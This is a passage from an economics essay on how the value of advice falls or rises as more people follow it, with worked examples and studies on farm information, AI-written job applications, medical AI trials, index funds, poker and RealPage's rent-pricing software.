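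Some groups got no advice. In others, an algorithm worked out each person's best reply to what the other two had produced in the previous round and added a little random noise. Each person saw their own figure under individual advice, while all three saw the average of the three best replies under collective advice. A last set of groups got individual advice that was secretly lowered by 8.25 units, the gap between the equilibrium output and the output that would earn the group the most. The table gives approximate results for the final round, taken from straight lines that the researchers fitted to all 25 rounds.

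| Advice | Output per person | Profit per person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 435 |
| Collective | 27.5 | 448 |
| Individual | 24.9 | 591 |
| Individual, set too low | 21.5 | 700 |

Sellers without advice started near the equilibrium and then drifted towards the output at which profit disappears. Individual advice stopped the drift, so its users ended up about 156 better off than sellers in groups without it. G was positive, the reverse of the two-firm example, and the simulated buyers paid a price of about 25 instead of 17. (The advice that was set too low is a case of advice that raises prices jointly.)

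Collective advice hardly helped, mainly because people didn't follow it closely. Over the rounds, their choices moved towards individual advice but not towards collective advice. If everyone had followed the collective advice exactly, they would have produced less and earned more than by following individual advice exactly. Rebholz and colleagues suggest that participants may have taken the word "individualized" as a sign of quality. Alternatively, sharing the advice may have undermined it, since a seller who expects two rivals to follow advice to cut production does best by producing more. The averages are rough because there were only about eleven groups for each kind of advice.

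### Cochrane's treadmill

A single farmer is too small to affect the price of wheat, so farmers are more tempted to expand than two firms that can watch each other. The American agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described the result in the 1950s as a treadmill. The first farmers to adopt a better method grow more, or grow the same amount more cheaply, and sell at the old price. As others copy them, total output rises and the price falls. The early gain disappears, the remaining farmers must adopt the method to stay in business, and the cycle repeats with the next improvement.

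Suppose 100 farms each sell 10 tonnes of grain at $100 a tonne, and free advice raises the yield of any farm that follows it by 10%. Suppose also that each 1% of extra total output lowers the price by $2. When a share λ of farms follows, the price is 100 − 20λ. A follower sells 11 tonnes at that price and a non-follower sells 10, so

V(λ) = 100 − 20λ and G(λ) = 100 − 220λ.

| Share of farms following, λ | V | G | W, per farm |
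|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| ½ | $90 | −$10 | $48 |
| 1 | $80 | −$120 | $90 |

W includes buyers' gains as well as farmers'. Unlike a share tip, the advice remains worth following even when everyone else follows it, because a farm that ignores it would still give up $80. But once more than about 45% of farms follow it, followers are worse off than if nobody had the advice. Farms that don't follow it fare even worse, losing $100 each when half the others follow it.

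Whether this happens depends on how much extra output lowers the price. If each 1% of extra output lowered the price by only 50 cents, followers would still be $45 better off when everyone followed. Food prices tend to respond strongly, because people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper and farmers can't quickly change how much they grow. *Farmers as Price Takers* (2005) describes how growing populations and incomes raise demand over time, which can offset higher yields. But if supply grows even slightly faster than demand, the price falls substantially.

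Farmers can keep the gain if those who follow the advice supply only a small part of the market. A district that grows a tiny share of the world's cotton will not move the world price even if every farmer there follows the same advice. Farmers also keep the gain if the advice saves them money without raising output. Advice that cuts wasted fertiliser by $100 a farm is worth $100 to each farm at every λ, unless the saving leads farmers to plant more.

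### Price broadcasts in Uganda

Uganda's Market Information Service collected crop prices in the main market centres and broadcast them on local FM radio. In *Getting Prices Right* (2009), Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott compared households with and without a radio and found signs that better-informed farmers had bargained for higher prices from the traders who came to their farms.

In a follow-up, *Estimating Impact in Partial vs. General Equilibrium* (2012), the same two economists found that the broadcasts had no effect on average crop revenue once farmers who couldn't hear them were included. Comparing farmers who could hear the broadcasts with those who couldn't, as before, still showed a large gain in crop revenue for the listeners, who got better prices and sold more of their harvest. But the broadcasts reached millions of farmers, and the extra crops lowered prices in the towns. Farmers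 who couldn't hear the broadcasts then sold less and earned less.

This is displacement, as among the French job seekers, except that here the lower price also helped the townspeople who bought the food.

Later trials give mixed results on whether price information helps even the farmers who receive it. *Impact of SMS-based agricultural information on Indian farmers* (2011) reports a trial in 100 villages in Maharashtra, where text messages about markets and weather had no reliable effect on the prices farmers received. In *Price Information, Inter-Village Networks, and 'Bargaining Spillovers'* (2022), Nyarko found that price information raised the prices Ghanaian farmers got for yams by 9% in the first year but had no effect on other crops. Farmers usually bargain over yams, so knowing the town price helps them negotiate. Nyarko speculates that farmers without the information may benefit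 too, for example because traders can't tell who has it. That would make G larger than V.

Bergquist, McIntosh and Startz (2026), in *Search Costs, Intermediation, and Trade*, also found no effect from price information alone, in a trial across 110 Ugandan subcounties with almost three million people. But Kudu, a free text-message service that connected buyers and sellers, narrowed price gaps between markets over three years without changing the average price. Farmers in areas with a surplus of maize got higher prices and people there paid more for food, while the reverse happened in areas with a shortage.

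Hardly any farmers used Kudu, and professional traders did nearly all the business on it. Farmers in surplus areas still gained because traders competed for their maize. Trade between markets that had Kudu rose by 7%, but overall trade rose by only 1%, partly because Kudu drew trade away from other routes. A simple comparison of markets with and without Kudu would have overestimated the overall rise by a factor of about three.

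But when Bergquist and colleagues simulated giving every market access to Kudu, the welfare gain was roughly four times as large. The treadmill starts when advice makes everyone produce more of the same thing for the same buyers. Kudu instead moved maize from places where it was cheap to places where it was scarce, and connecting more places left fewer people at a disadvantage.

Traders can also pass on part of their gain to consumers. Wiseman (2023), in *Essays on the Role of Information in Development Economics*, found that information about prices and tariffs raised traders' profits and lowered consumer prices.

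### Weather forecasts when every farmer responds

Monsoon forecasts seem to be valuable to the farmers who get them. Indian farmers have to decide what to plant before they know when the rains will come, and a three-week delay has historically cut rice yields by 2.7–4.5% and cotton yields by 6.9–11.5%. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with five farmers from each of 250 villages in the state of Telangana. They offered some villages a forecast about 40 days before the monsoon arrived.

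In those villages, farmers' beliefs about the arrival date were 26% closer to the truth. The forecast that year was for an average monsoon, so its effect depended on what farmers had expected. Those who had expected late rain planted more land, grew more cash crops and raised their farm investment by 0.31 standard deviations compared with similar farmers who had no forecast. Those who had expected early rain planted less land and may have put more into other businesses. Food consumption per person rose by 7% overall. The effects on farm profits are less clear, partly because floods hit many of the villages in July.

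The trial was far too small to move crop prices, so it shows what a forecast is worth when λ is close to zero. If every farmer in Telangana had received the same forecast, prices probably still wouldn't have changed much that year. Farmers' expectations were about right on average, so the forecast led some to plant more and others to plant less. The researchers divided farmers into three groups by their expectations, and the average rise in investment across the groups was only about 0.08 standard deviations.

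A forecast that surprised everyone in the same direction would be different. Suppose it predicts an unusually good season, farmers plant 5% more land, and yields turn out 5% above normal. The harvest is then about 10% larger and, with the price response in the grain example, the price falls by about 20%, compared with 10% if farmers had not planted more. Income from crops drops by 12% instead of 5.5%, before counting the cost of planting the extra land. A forecast of a bad season would do the opposite, since farmers would plant less when yields were poor, and those who still had a crop would sell it at a higher price.

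An accurate forecast that everyone uses could therefore make food prices swing more from year to year, while still saving individual farmers from planting crops that fail. Storage would soften the swings, as would trade with regions that had different weather. No trial has tested this directly. *Scaling Agricultural Policy Interventions* models a subsidy for modern farm inputs in Uganda and finds that both the average effect and who benefits can differ between a small trial and a national programme.

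Advice that mainly prevents losses is probably less exposed to the treadmill, because saving a harvest in a flooded district matters a great deal to the farmer but adds little to the country's supply of rice. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) studied a digital advice service that reaches millions of smallholders in eastern India, by varying when 13,675 rice farmers got access. Yields rose modestly and the chance of losing a crop fell a lot, with most of the gains in areas hit by certain kinds of bad weather.

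### How a job application works as a signal

Applicants also compete with each other, but when their advantages cancel out, there may be no price cut that benefits anyone else, and employers can lose information about them.

An employer usually can't see how able an applicant is, but a carefully tailored cover letter can reveal it indirectly if able people find such a letter easier to write. Michael Spence set out this idea in 1973, using education as the main example. Suppose half of applicants are strong and worth $100 to an employer, and the other half are weak and worth $40. Writing a good letter takes effort, which a strong applicant values at $20 and a weak one at $80. If employers pay $100 to people with good letters and $40 to the rest, a letter raises pay by $60. Strong applicants therefore write one and are left with $80 after subtracting their effort, while weak applicants don't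 and get $40. The letter separates the two groups perfectly even though it contains nothing an employer could check.

Now an AI system writes an equally good letter for free. The first weak applicant to use it gets $100 instead of $40. Once everyone uses it, employers can't tell the groups apart and pay everyone the average, $70. A strong applicant who went back to writing by hand would get the same $70 but put in $20 worth of effort, so V is still $20. But G is −$10 for strong applicants, who used to keep $80, and $30 for weak ones.

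W is positive in this example, at $10 per applicant, because people no longer spend effort on letters and employers hire everyone anyway. In a real job market, employers choose between applicants, and without a signal they can choose the wrong one.

### What AI did to cover letters on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications on Freelancer.com, where people bid for small coding jobs and send a short written proposal with each bid. They used a language model to measure how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, and click data to measure how long the applicant spent on the proposal.

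Before language models came into wide use, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved an applicant's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had reason to value tailoring because it reflected effort, and applicants who made more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully.

In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that wrote proposals automatically. Among proposals written with it, the more tailored ones tended to take less effort. After AI writing spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person hired would finish the job.

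To estimate who lost, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before AI, then simulated it with the same jobs and workers but no written signal.

| | Change when proposals reveal nothing |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Jobs that lead to a hire | −1.5% |
| Workers' total gain from the market | −4% |
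| Employers' total gain | Up by less than 1% |
| Workers and employers together | −1% |

The most able workers lost the most because they tended to have slightly higher costs, so they could not win jobs by underbidding. Their reputation on the site didn't help them either, since everything employers could observe about workers, apart from the proposal, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Employers hired worse workers but paid them less, and the two effects almost cancelled out. The total loss was small partly because workers saved the effort of writing.

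These simulated figures probably overstate the loss from AI writing alone, because the simulation removes the signal completely. Real applicants can still reveal something through what they ask an AI model to include and whether they check the result. The simulation also leaves out any help AI gives with the coding itself.

### When better writing helps employers

Writing help can make applications more informative, because bad spelling and clumsy sentences can hide a good programmer's experience. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, supports this with an experiment on nearly half a million people joining an online job platform. A randomly chosen group got software that corrected the spelling, grammar and style of their résumés. Employers hired them about 8% more often and were no less satisfied with their work. If good writing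 had mainly been a sign of ability, employers who relied on it should have been disappointed.

The 8% measures V. G would be smaller if some of the extra hires came at the expense of applicants without the software.

The two sets of findings are compatible because the tools do different things. The quality of an application depends partly on the applicant's ability and partly on things an employer doesn't care about, such as whether a programmer writes in a second language. Software that corrects grammar removes some of the differences employers don't care about. A tool that reads the job advert and writes the whole proposal also removes differences that reflect ability, because able applicants used to read the advert more carefully than others.

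An AI writing tool can help the job applicants who have it while others don't. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that access to an AI cover-letter tool on a large job platform raised applicants' chances of hearing back from employers. Applicants who spent longer editing the AI's draft also did better. But after the tool arrived, the link between a tailored letter and a reply weakened by about half, and employers paid more attention to work histories instead. This shift is harder on newcomers, who have no work history to show and are less able to make up for it with a good letter.

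## Advice that keeps or gains value when everyone follows it

Advice keeps its value when one person's result doesn't depend on whether others follow it too. A smoke alarm works just as well when every house on the street has one, unlike an AI-written cover letter, which stops helping an applicant once every rival has one. When results are independent in this way, the gain from following the advice, V, is the same at every λ, and so is the users' net gain, G.

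Household safety advice usually keeps its value when everyone follows it, though advice to fit a burglar alarm may not. A visible alarm can send a burglar next door, but if every house has one, alarms give burglars no reason to prefer one house to another. Engineering advice usually keeps its value too. How thick a beam must be to hold up a floor doesn't depend on what other builders use, although the price of steel could rise if many builders buy the same kind.

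Instructions for fixing a software crash work for any number of users. When the advice is to install a security fix, the value of following it can even rise after the fix comes out. Attackers study published fixes to find the hole, so people who don't install the fix may be in more danger than before, while those who do are no safer than the first user was.

### Two trials of AI advice in medicine

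Diagnostic advice keeps its value when everyone follows it, because one patient's correct diagnosis doesn't make another's less correct. It is harder to show that AI advice improves medical decisions in the first place.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of an AI tool at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Several of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used. Whenever a clinician finished part of a patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the tool reviewed it in the background. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician had to read a red alert before continuing.

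Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians in a study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians then reviewed the records for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

The evidence that patients got healthier is weaker. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The tool also prompted clinicians to fill in missing details, so part of the improvement may reflect better records rather than better care.

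The second trial, MASAI, tested AI in breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each scan. The AI scored each scan for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or ordinary screening.

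In a trial of breast cancer screening, screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods gave false alarms to 1.5% of women without cancer. The main measure was cancers that appeared between screenings, which tend to be more aggressive. These occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as a 12% reduction, but the difference could easily be chance. The trial aimed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did.

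Both gains should remain when everyone uses the AI. When a clinician in Nairobi corrects a prescription or a radiologist in Sweden spots a tumour, no other patient's care gets worse. In Sweden, wide use could even add to the gain. Lund University reports that AI cut the radiologists' reading by 44%, so 100,000 women would need about 112,000 readings instead of 200,000. AJMC quotes Jessie Gommers, the study's lead author, as saying that the time saved might shorten waits for patients.

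A second opinion would lose value if every hospital used the same software, because a patient who went to another hospital might get the same mistake again. Penda's results depended on getting clinicians to use the tool. They had used an earlier version in only about 60% of visits, and errors fell further once Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. A national rollout without that effort might achieve less because fewer clinicians followed the advice, not because too many did.

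### Antibiotics, vaccines and referrals

Some medical advice does affect other patients. Antibiotics kill the bacteria they work on and leave the resistant ones to spread. Suppose an antibiotic shortens a bacterial infection by 5 days unless the bacteria are resistant, and that 40% of infections will be resistant if everyone who falls ill takes it. If a share λ of them take it, the gain to a patient with a bacterial infection is

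V(λ) = 5(1 − 0.4λ) days.

Now suppose that half of the people who fall ill have a virus, which antibiotics can't treat. If everyone takes the drug, patients with bacterial infections gain 3 days and the rest gain nothing, an average of 1.5 days. If an adviser can tell the two groups apart, only patients with bacterial infections take the drug. They gain 4 days each, and the average rises to 2. Better diagnosis therefore helps the patient and helps keep the drug effective. Korom and colleagues give an example of a red alert that led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. If such alerts are common, wide use of the tool should slow the spread of resistance.

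As more people get vaccinated, each person needs the advice less, but the total gain, W, grows. In the earlier example, when nobody else was vaccinated, an unvaccinated person had a 20% risk of falling ill and a vaccinated person had a 4% risk. Both risks halved once half the population was vaccinated, and the table assumes that they keep falling linearly. The last column counts the cases that another 100 vaccinations would prevent, and all other figures are in percentage points.

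| Share vaccinated, λ | V | G | W | Cases prevented per 100 more vaccinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 36 |
| ½ | 8 | 18 | 14 | 20 |
| ⅞ | 2 | 19.5 | 19.25 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 4 |

Suppose that the trouble of getting vaccinated is as bad as a 2% risk of the disease. Once seven-eighths of people are vaccinated, the risk to each of the rest has fallen to 2%, so they gain nothing overall by getting vaccinated. But 100 more vaccinations would still prevent 8 cases, 6 of them among other people. An AI adviser that considered only its user's interests would then stop recommending the vaccine, although the population would be better off if everyone had it.

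Advice to see a specialist can be right for every patient and still lose value, because clinics have limited appointments. If an AI model correctly refers 200 people to a clinic that can treat 100 this year, half of them only join a waiting list. But if half of the clinic's patients previously didn't need treatment, referring only people who do would double the number it helps. As with antibiotics, much of the value of widely used advice can come from telling some people that they don't need treatment.

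### Index funds and the people who still do research

An index fund buys all the shares in a market in proportion to their total value, so its investors don't pay for research. Before costs, they earn the market's return, and so do all other investors together, because they own the rest of the same shares. If research and trading cost the other investors 0.7% a year and the index fund costs 0.1%, index investors earn 0.6 percentage points a year more than the others' average. William Sharpe set out this arithmetic in 1991, and it holds as long as some investors don't use index funds.

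However, individual investors can differ greatly from the average. As more people choose index funds, fewer do research, prices become less accurate, and a skilled researcher can earn more from the pricing errors. The Grossman–Stiglitz argument implies that research should at some point become as attractive as the index fund, and λ should then stop rising.

If everyone bought the index fund, nobody would compare a company's price with its prospects, so a failing company could keep its high price and keep attracting new savings. The advice is good for almost any individual saver, but it depends on some people ignoring it. AI could move λ in either direction. GPT-5.2 steered nearly all of Choukhmane and colleagues' simulated savers into diversified funds, but AI also makes individual companies easier to research.

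### Unbeatable play in poker

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that if such a game has a finite number of possible moves, each player has a strategy that secures the best result they can guarantee. This strategy usually involves choosing at random. In rock–paper–scissors, for example, it means randomly playing each move a third of the time.

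Poker works similarly. Suppose the pot holds $100, and one player is equally likely to have an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. That player can bet another $100, and the opponent can then match the bet or fold. The unbeatable strategy is to bet every time with the good hand and half the time with the worthless one, so one bet in three is a bluff. An opponent who matches the bet risks $100 to win $200 and breaks even on average. The bettor averages $75 whatever the opponent does.

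Someone who bluffed every time would average $100 against an opponent who always folded, but only $50 against one who never did. The unbeatable strategy guarantees an average of at least $75, even if the opponent has had the same advice. In return, the player gives up the chance of the extra $25.

Unbeatable play still makes money from cruder mistakes, such as folding a hand that can't lose. Suppose these mistakes cost an untrained player an average of $5 a hand against someone who follows the advice, and that two untrained players are evenly matched. If a share λ of opponents follow the advice, a follower wins an average of 5(1 − λ) dollars a hand and a non-follower loses an average of 5λ dollars. V is therefore $5 at every λ, while G falls from $5 to zero as λ rises from 0 to 1, and W is always zero. When everyone follows the advice, players break even on average, or lose a little if a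 casino takes a cut of each pot, but anyone who stops following it does $5 a hand worse.

The guarantee doesn't hold in games with three or more players, where two of them can hurt a third even without meaning to. The random choices also have to be private. If an AI model told all its users to start with rock, or if opponents could find out its choices by asking it the same question, its users would be easy to beat.

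### When followers gain at their customers' expense

Advice gains value as more people follow it when they benefit from doing the same thing. For example, a new file format may be worth adopting only once enough others have switched. Popular software can also improve because more users find and report more faults, and the fixes help all of them. But sellers can also gain by acting together at their customers' expense.

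In the two-firm example, both firms earned less when each pursued its own best interest. If an adviser persuaded both to restrict output, each would earn 139 more at their buyers' expense, but either could then earn a further 156 by breaking away. Here V is −156 and G is 139, so both firms gain from the advice only if neither breaks away.

The American company RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and has used private data from competing landlords to do so. The more landlords use the software, the more each of them could charge. When one building raises its rent, some tenants move down the street, but if the buildings there use the same software and raise their rents too, fewer tenants have a cheaper place to go.

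*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) tested whether this happened, using data on apartment buildings in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used such software, nearly all of it from RealPage or LRO, a rival that RealPage bought in 2017. Property managers reportedly accepted 80–90% of the recommended rents.

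Some of the results favour the software. In the recession of 2008–10, buildings that used it had lower rents and fewer empty apartments than similar buildings without it. In the recovery, they had higher rents and more empty apartments. This suggests that the software helped landlords respond faster to the market.

But users also charged higher rents and had more empty apartments in neighbourhoods where more of the other buildings used the same software. Faster responses alone can't explain this, because they should move rents and occupancy in the same direction. A neighbourhood's popularity can't explain it either, because it would raise rents but leave fewer apartments empty. The number of neighbouring buildings using the other company's software made no detectable difference.

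Higher costs in those neighbourhoods could still produce the same pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how tenants choose between apartments and compared two explanations of the rents. Before RealPage bought LRO, rents among users of the same software fitted better with landlords maximizing their joint profit than with each maximizing its own. The difference was $25 a month per apartment in 2019. Across the 4.2 million apartments that used the software, that is about $1.3 billion a year, though the paper gives $1.5 billion.

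Other estimates are higher. Slides by Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) from the same month give $53 a month. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination. It estimated $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, a summary by the housing advocacy group NLIHC. The wide range is a reason to trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

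None of this proves that landlords agreed to fix prices. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out that shared information can change rents even when every landlord acts alone. They propose a way to separate that effect from collusion.

### RealPage's defence and the legal outcome

RealPage denies wrongdoing. It says its use of private data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, partly because the rents tenants pay are typically lower than advertised ones. The results from the recession support this defence, but the extra vacancies in neighbourhoods with many users count against it.

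Doane, Froeb and colleagues, in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, put the rise in rents at only about 1.5% and argue that it should be small. American apartment buildings are about 94% full, so tenants who leave one building often can't move into the next, and landlords gain little by coordinating. They also argue that landlords who can see each other's vacancies have more reason to cut rents when their rivals have space. Two of the four have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases. Their argument makes a huge overcharge unlikely, but an overcharge of $25 a month would still cost a tenant $300 a year.

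In November 2025 the US Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage. The settlement bars the software from using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and lets RealPage train its models only on private data at least 12 months old. It also requires RealPage to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts, and to accept a monitor. RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing. Doane and colleagues object that the ban on current data removes information that could make landlords compete harder.

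Renters also sued, and in October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists dozens of landlords and property managers that settled. They deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right. If renters overpaid by $25 a month on 4.2 million apartments, they would have overpaid by $360 million in about three and a half months.

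Other cases continue, and several states maintain that the federal settlement doesn't end their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). A federal judge has blocked a New York law against setting rents with such software, because RealPage was "marginally" likely to win its argument that the law restricts free speech (Law360, *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*).

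### When users stop checking

Even advice that doesn't cause crowding can slowly lose value if people come to rely on it and stop finding things out for themselves. In Chen and colleagues' treatment example, advice leads a doctor to skip useful tests. Of the patients, 10% are severely ill, 30% are low-risk, and the treatment would harm the other 60%. Without AI, the doctor's decisions are worth an average of 0.364 per patient, out of a possible 0.60.

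Now an AI system identifies the severely ill perfectly but can't separate the other two groups. The doctor treats only the patients it flags, because the treatment would harm two out of three of the rest. The average result across all patients falls to 0.300, 17.6% worse than without AI. The doctor saves effort worth 0.244 to them, more than the 0.064 lost in results, but the patients bear that loss.

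A somewhat better AI may not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues prove that wherever such harm is possible, results can get worse before they improve as the advice becomes more informative. The advice can discourage doctors from running tests when it is not yet accurate enough to replace those tests.

Their model has only one user, so the loss doesn't depend on λ. It would grow with λ if one user's checks also protected others, for example by giving them early warning of a mistake. Suppose an AI model makes a particular mistake, and 100 clinics using it each see one case where it matters. If each clinic has a 5% chance of checking its case properly, the chance that nobody catches the mistake is 0.6%. If each clinic's chance of checking falls to 0.5%, its own risk barely changes, but the chance that nobody catches the mistake rises to 61%.

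The two medical trials give some reason to think that AI advice need not weaken people's judgement. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had it. They seem to have learned to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out, though they may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert. The design may have helped, since the tool commented only after a clinician had written something. In Sweden, many scans had one human reader instead of two, and screening still found more cancers, so less human checking need not make results worse if what replaces it is good enough.

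### When experts stop publishing

AI advice also depends on people continuing to produce new information, but publishers earn less when AI takes their visitors. In *AI and the Future of Humanity’s Knowledge*, Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet (2026) argue that this could weaken AI too. Experts would publish less high-quality work, AI systems would learn from worse material, and the quality of both would decline.

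Users might not notice this loss from their own experience. Suppose that an answer is worth 100 and takes 10 worth of effort to find without AI and none with it, and that its value falls by 40λ as more people use AI and experts publish less. AI still saves each user 10, so V is 10 at every λ. But G is 10 − 40λ, which is negative once more than a quarter of people use AI and reaches −30 when everyone does. People surveyed about whether AI saves them effort would still say that it does.

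This argument holds only if AI is good enough to take experts' readers but not good enough to do their original work. Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet think this describes the present, but accept that people's advantage over AI "may narrow over time". They also acknowledge that AI helps human experts work faster. If AI systems can investigate and check facts for themselves, the supply of new information could grow even as human publishers earn less. Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet's case rests on a theoretical model, which shows that such a decline is possible but not how large it would be.

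Some proposals would make AI companies pay for the material they use and tax digital businesses to support high-quality media. Newspapers and websites that depend on visitors for income need this support most. Much medical research has other sources of money. For example, the Swedish Cancer Society and public funds paid for the MASAI trial, and they don't lose income when someone asks a chatbot about its results.

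## Why sellers of advice limit, blur or personalise it

Unlike a newspaper, someone with a profitable forecast can make money from it without selling it. A person who knows that a share selling at 100 is worth 110 can buy the share. Telling others pushes up the price and leaves less profit for the forecaster, so it is puzzling that anyone would sell such a tip.

### Using a forecast or selling it

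A forecaster may sell a tip because they have too little money to use it fully. In the share example, if a fraction λ of investors act on the tip, their total gain is 10λ(1 − λ) when averaged over all investors in the market. On the same scale, a forecaster who can buy only as much as a tenth of all investors makes 0.9 by trading alone, while selling the tip to half the market for 5 each brings in 2.5. A forecaster who could buy as much as half the market would also make 2.5 by trading alone, and would not need customers.

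The small forecaster does even better by buying first and selling the tip afterwards, making 0.9 on the shares and about 2.0 from customers. *Advertising Arbitrage* (Kovbasyuk and Pagano, 2020) shows that traders who can't wait long for a price to correct itself can also gain by publicising what they know, because this speeds up the correction. They do best to publicise only a few shares, because too many claims overload investors' attention.

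Selling a tip also spreads the risk of acting on it. A tip that is right 60% of the time can ruin someone who bets everything on it, whereas a thousand subscribers can each bet a little. Some forecasts have more uses than one person could make of them, such as a weather forecast that helps a million farmers decide when to plant.

Forecasts can also build a reputation worth more than the forecasts themselves. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into...*, describes how Leopold Aschenbrenner went from publishing a widely read AI forecast to running a $1.5 billion hedge fund.

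These answers help show when a buyer should be suspicious of a sale. Suppose a $50 newsletter claims that its picks beat the market by 20% a year. An author with $10,000 of savings would make an extra $2,000 a year by following the picks, while 1,000 subscribers would pay $50,000, so selling makes sense. But if the author claims to have done this for 20 years, the $10,000 should have grown to more than $380,000, even if the market itself had returned nothing. Other people would also have been eager to have the author invest their money. A longer or better claimed record makes the $50 price harder to explain.

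The suspicion is weaker for tips on small companies, where nobody can invest much without moving the price. It doesn't apply to a diagnosis, which the doctor can't personally use. Buyers should also ask what else the seller gains. In *Markets for Information*, Cabrales and Gottardi (2013) study traders who sell reports that buyers can't verify, and find that a report's quality depends on the seller's conflicts of interest.

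### How many people to sell to

A seller can charge at most V, the gain from following the advice, because that is what a customer gives up by not buying. The table compares the share tip with the advice on the wound dressing, with each percentage point of infection risk valued at 1. Revenue is per person in the market, and extra copies of the advice cost nothing.

| Share served, λ | Price of share tip | Revenue | Price of dressing advice | Revenue |
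|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 7.5 | 1.9 | 6 | 1.5 |
| ½ | 5 | 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| ¾ | 2.5 | 1.9 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The seller of the tip does best by turning away half the market, while the seller of the dressing advice should serve everyone.

Spreading the advice to switch to the new file format is even more profitable, because V reaches 12 when everyone follows it. But customers' net gain before paying for the advice, G, is only 2, so a seller who charged 12 would leave them 10 worse off than if the advice had never existed. Advice can therefore sell well without making its users better off.

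Limiting sales works only if customers believe the seller will stick to the limit. Once half the market has paid 5 for the share tip, the seller is tempted to offer it to the other half for less. If the first customers are still buying the share, their gain shrinks. Customers who expect this will pay less from the start, so the seller needs to commit firmly to the limit, for example by publishing a cap on subscribers.

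Customers can also undermine a limit on sales by passing the advice on. *Information Sale on Network*, by Do, Han and Li (2024), models buyers who share what they learn with their friends. In one numerical example, a buyer whose friends have no data would pay 0.80 for it. If two friends both buy, each would pay only 0.09, because each learns a lot from the other. The seller therefore earns far more by selling to only one of them. When the buyers' own information is poor enough, the seller earns most by selling to the largest group in which no two people share with each other. If everyone shares with everyone, that group is a single person.

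### Adding errors on purpose

A seller can also serve the whole market but make the forecast less precise. Admati and Pfleiderer (1986), in *A monopolistic market for information*, studied a seller who knows exactly what an asset is worth. If many traders bought this knowledge and acted on it, the asset's price would reveal it to those who hadn't. The seller therefore adds random errors, and earns the most by adding a different error to each customer's copy.

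Traders who are less sure of a forecast bet less on it, so noise trading hides more of what they know. If each customer's copy has a separate error, the errors also cancel out across many customers, so each copy still contains evidence that its owner can combine with the price.

The table uses the formulas in *Noise and aggregation of information in large markets* (García and Urošević, 2004) to show what happens when everyone buys a copy of the advice with its own error. It assumes that risk aversion is 1 and that the asset's value and the random supply per trader each have a variance of 1.

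| Variance of the added error | How much of the value the price reveals | Most a customer would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 0.106 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.203 |
| 0.25 | 94% | 0.106 |
| 0.01 | 99.99% | 0.005 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 |

The most profitable error for the seller is as large as the uncertainty about the asset itself. Selling a more precise version to only half the market would bring in at most 0.173 per trader in the market. If every copy had the same error, the seller could make no more than about 0.149, however many customers they served.

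Customers in the model know how rough their copies are, so the seller isn't defrauding them. The result depends on plenty of noise trading. García and Urošević show that if noise trading is tiny compared with the number of traders, the seller should offer the roughest forecast that still counts as information, and only to a fraction of the market. In *Information Sales and Strategic Trading*, García and Sangiorgi (2011) consider traders who take account of their own effect on prices, and find that the best plan is to sell either very imprecise information to as many people as possible or very precise information to a few.

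### Selling advice to competing firms

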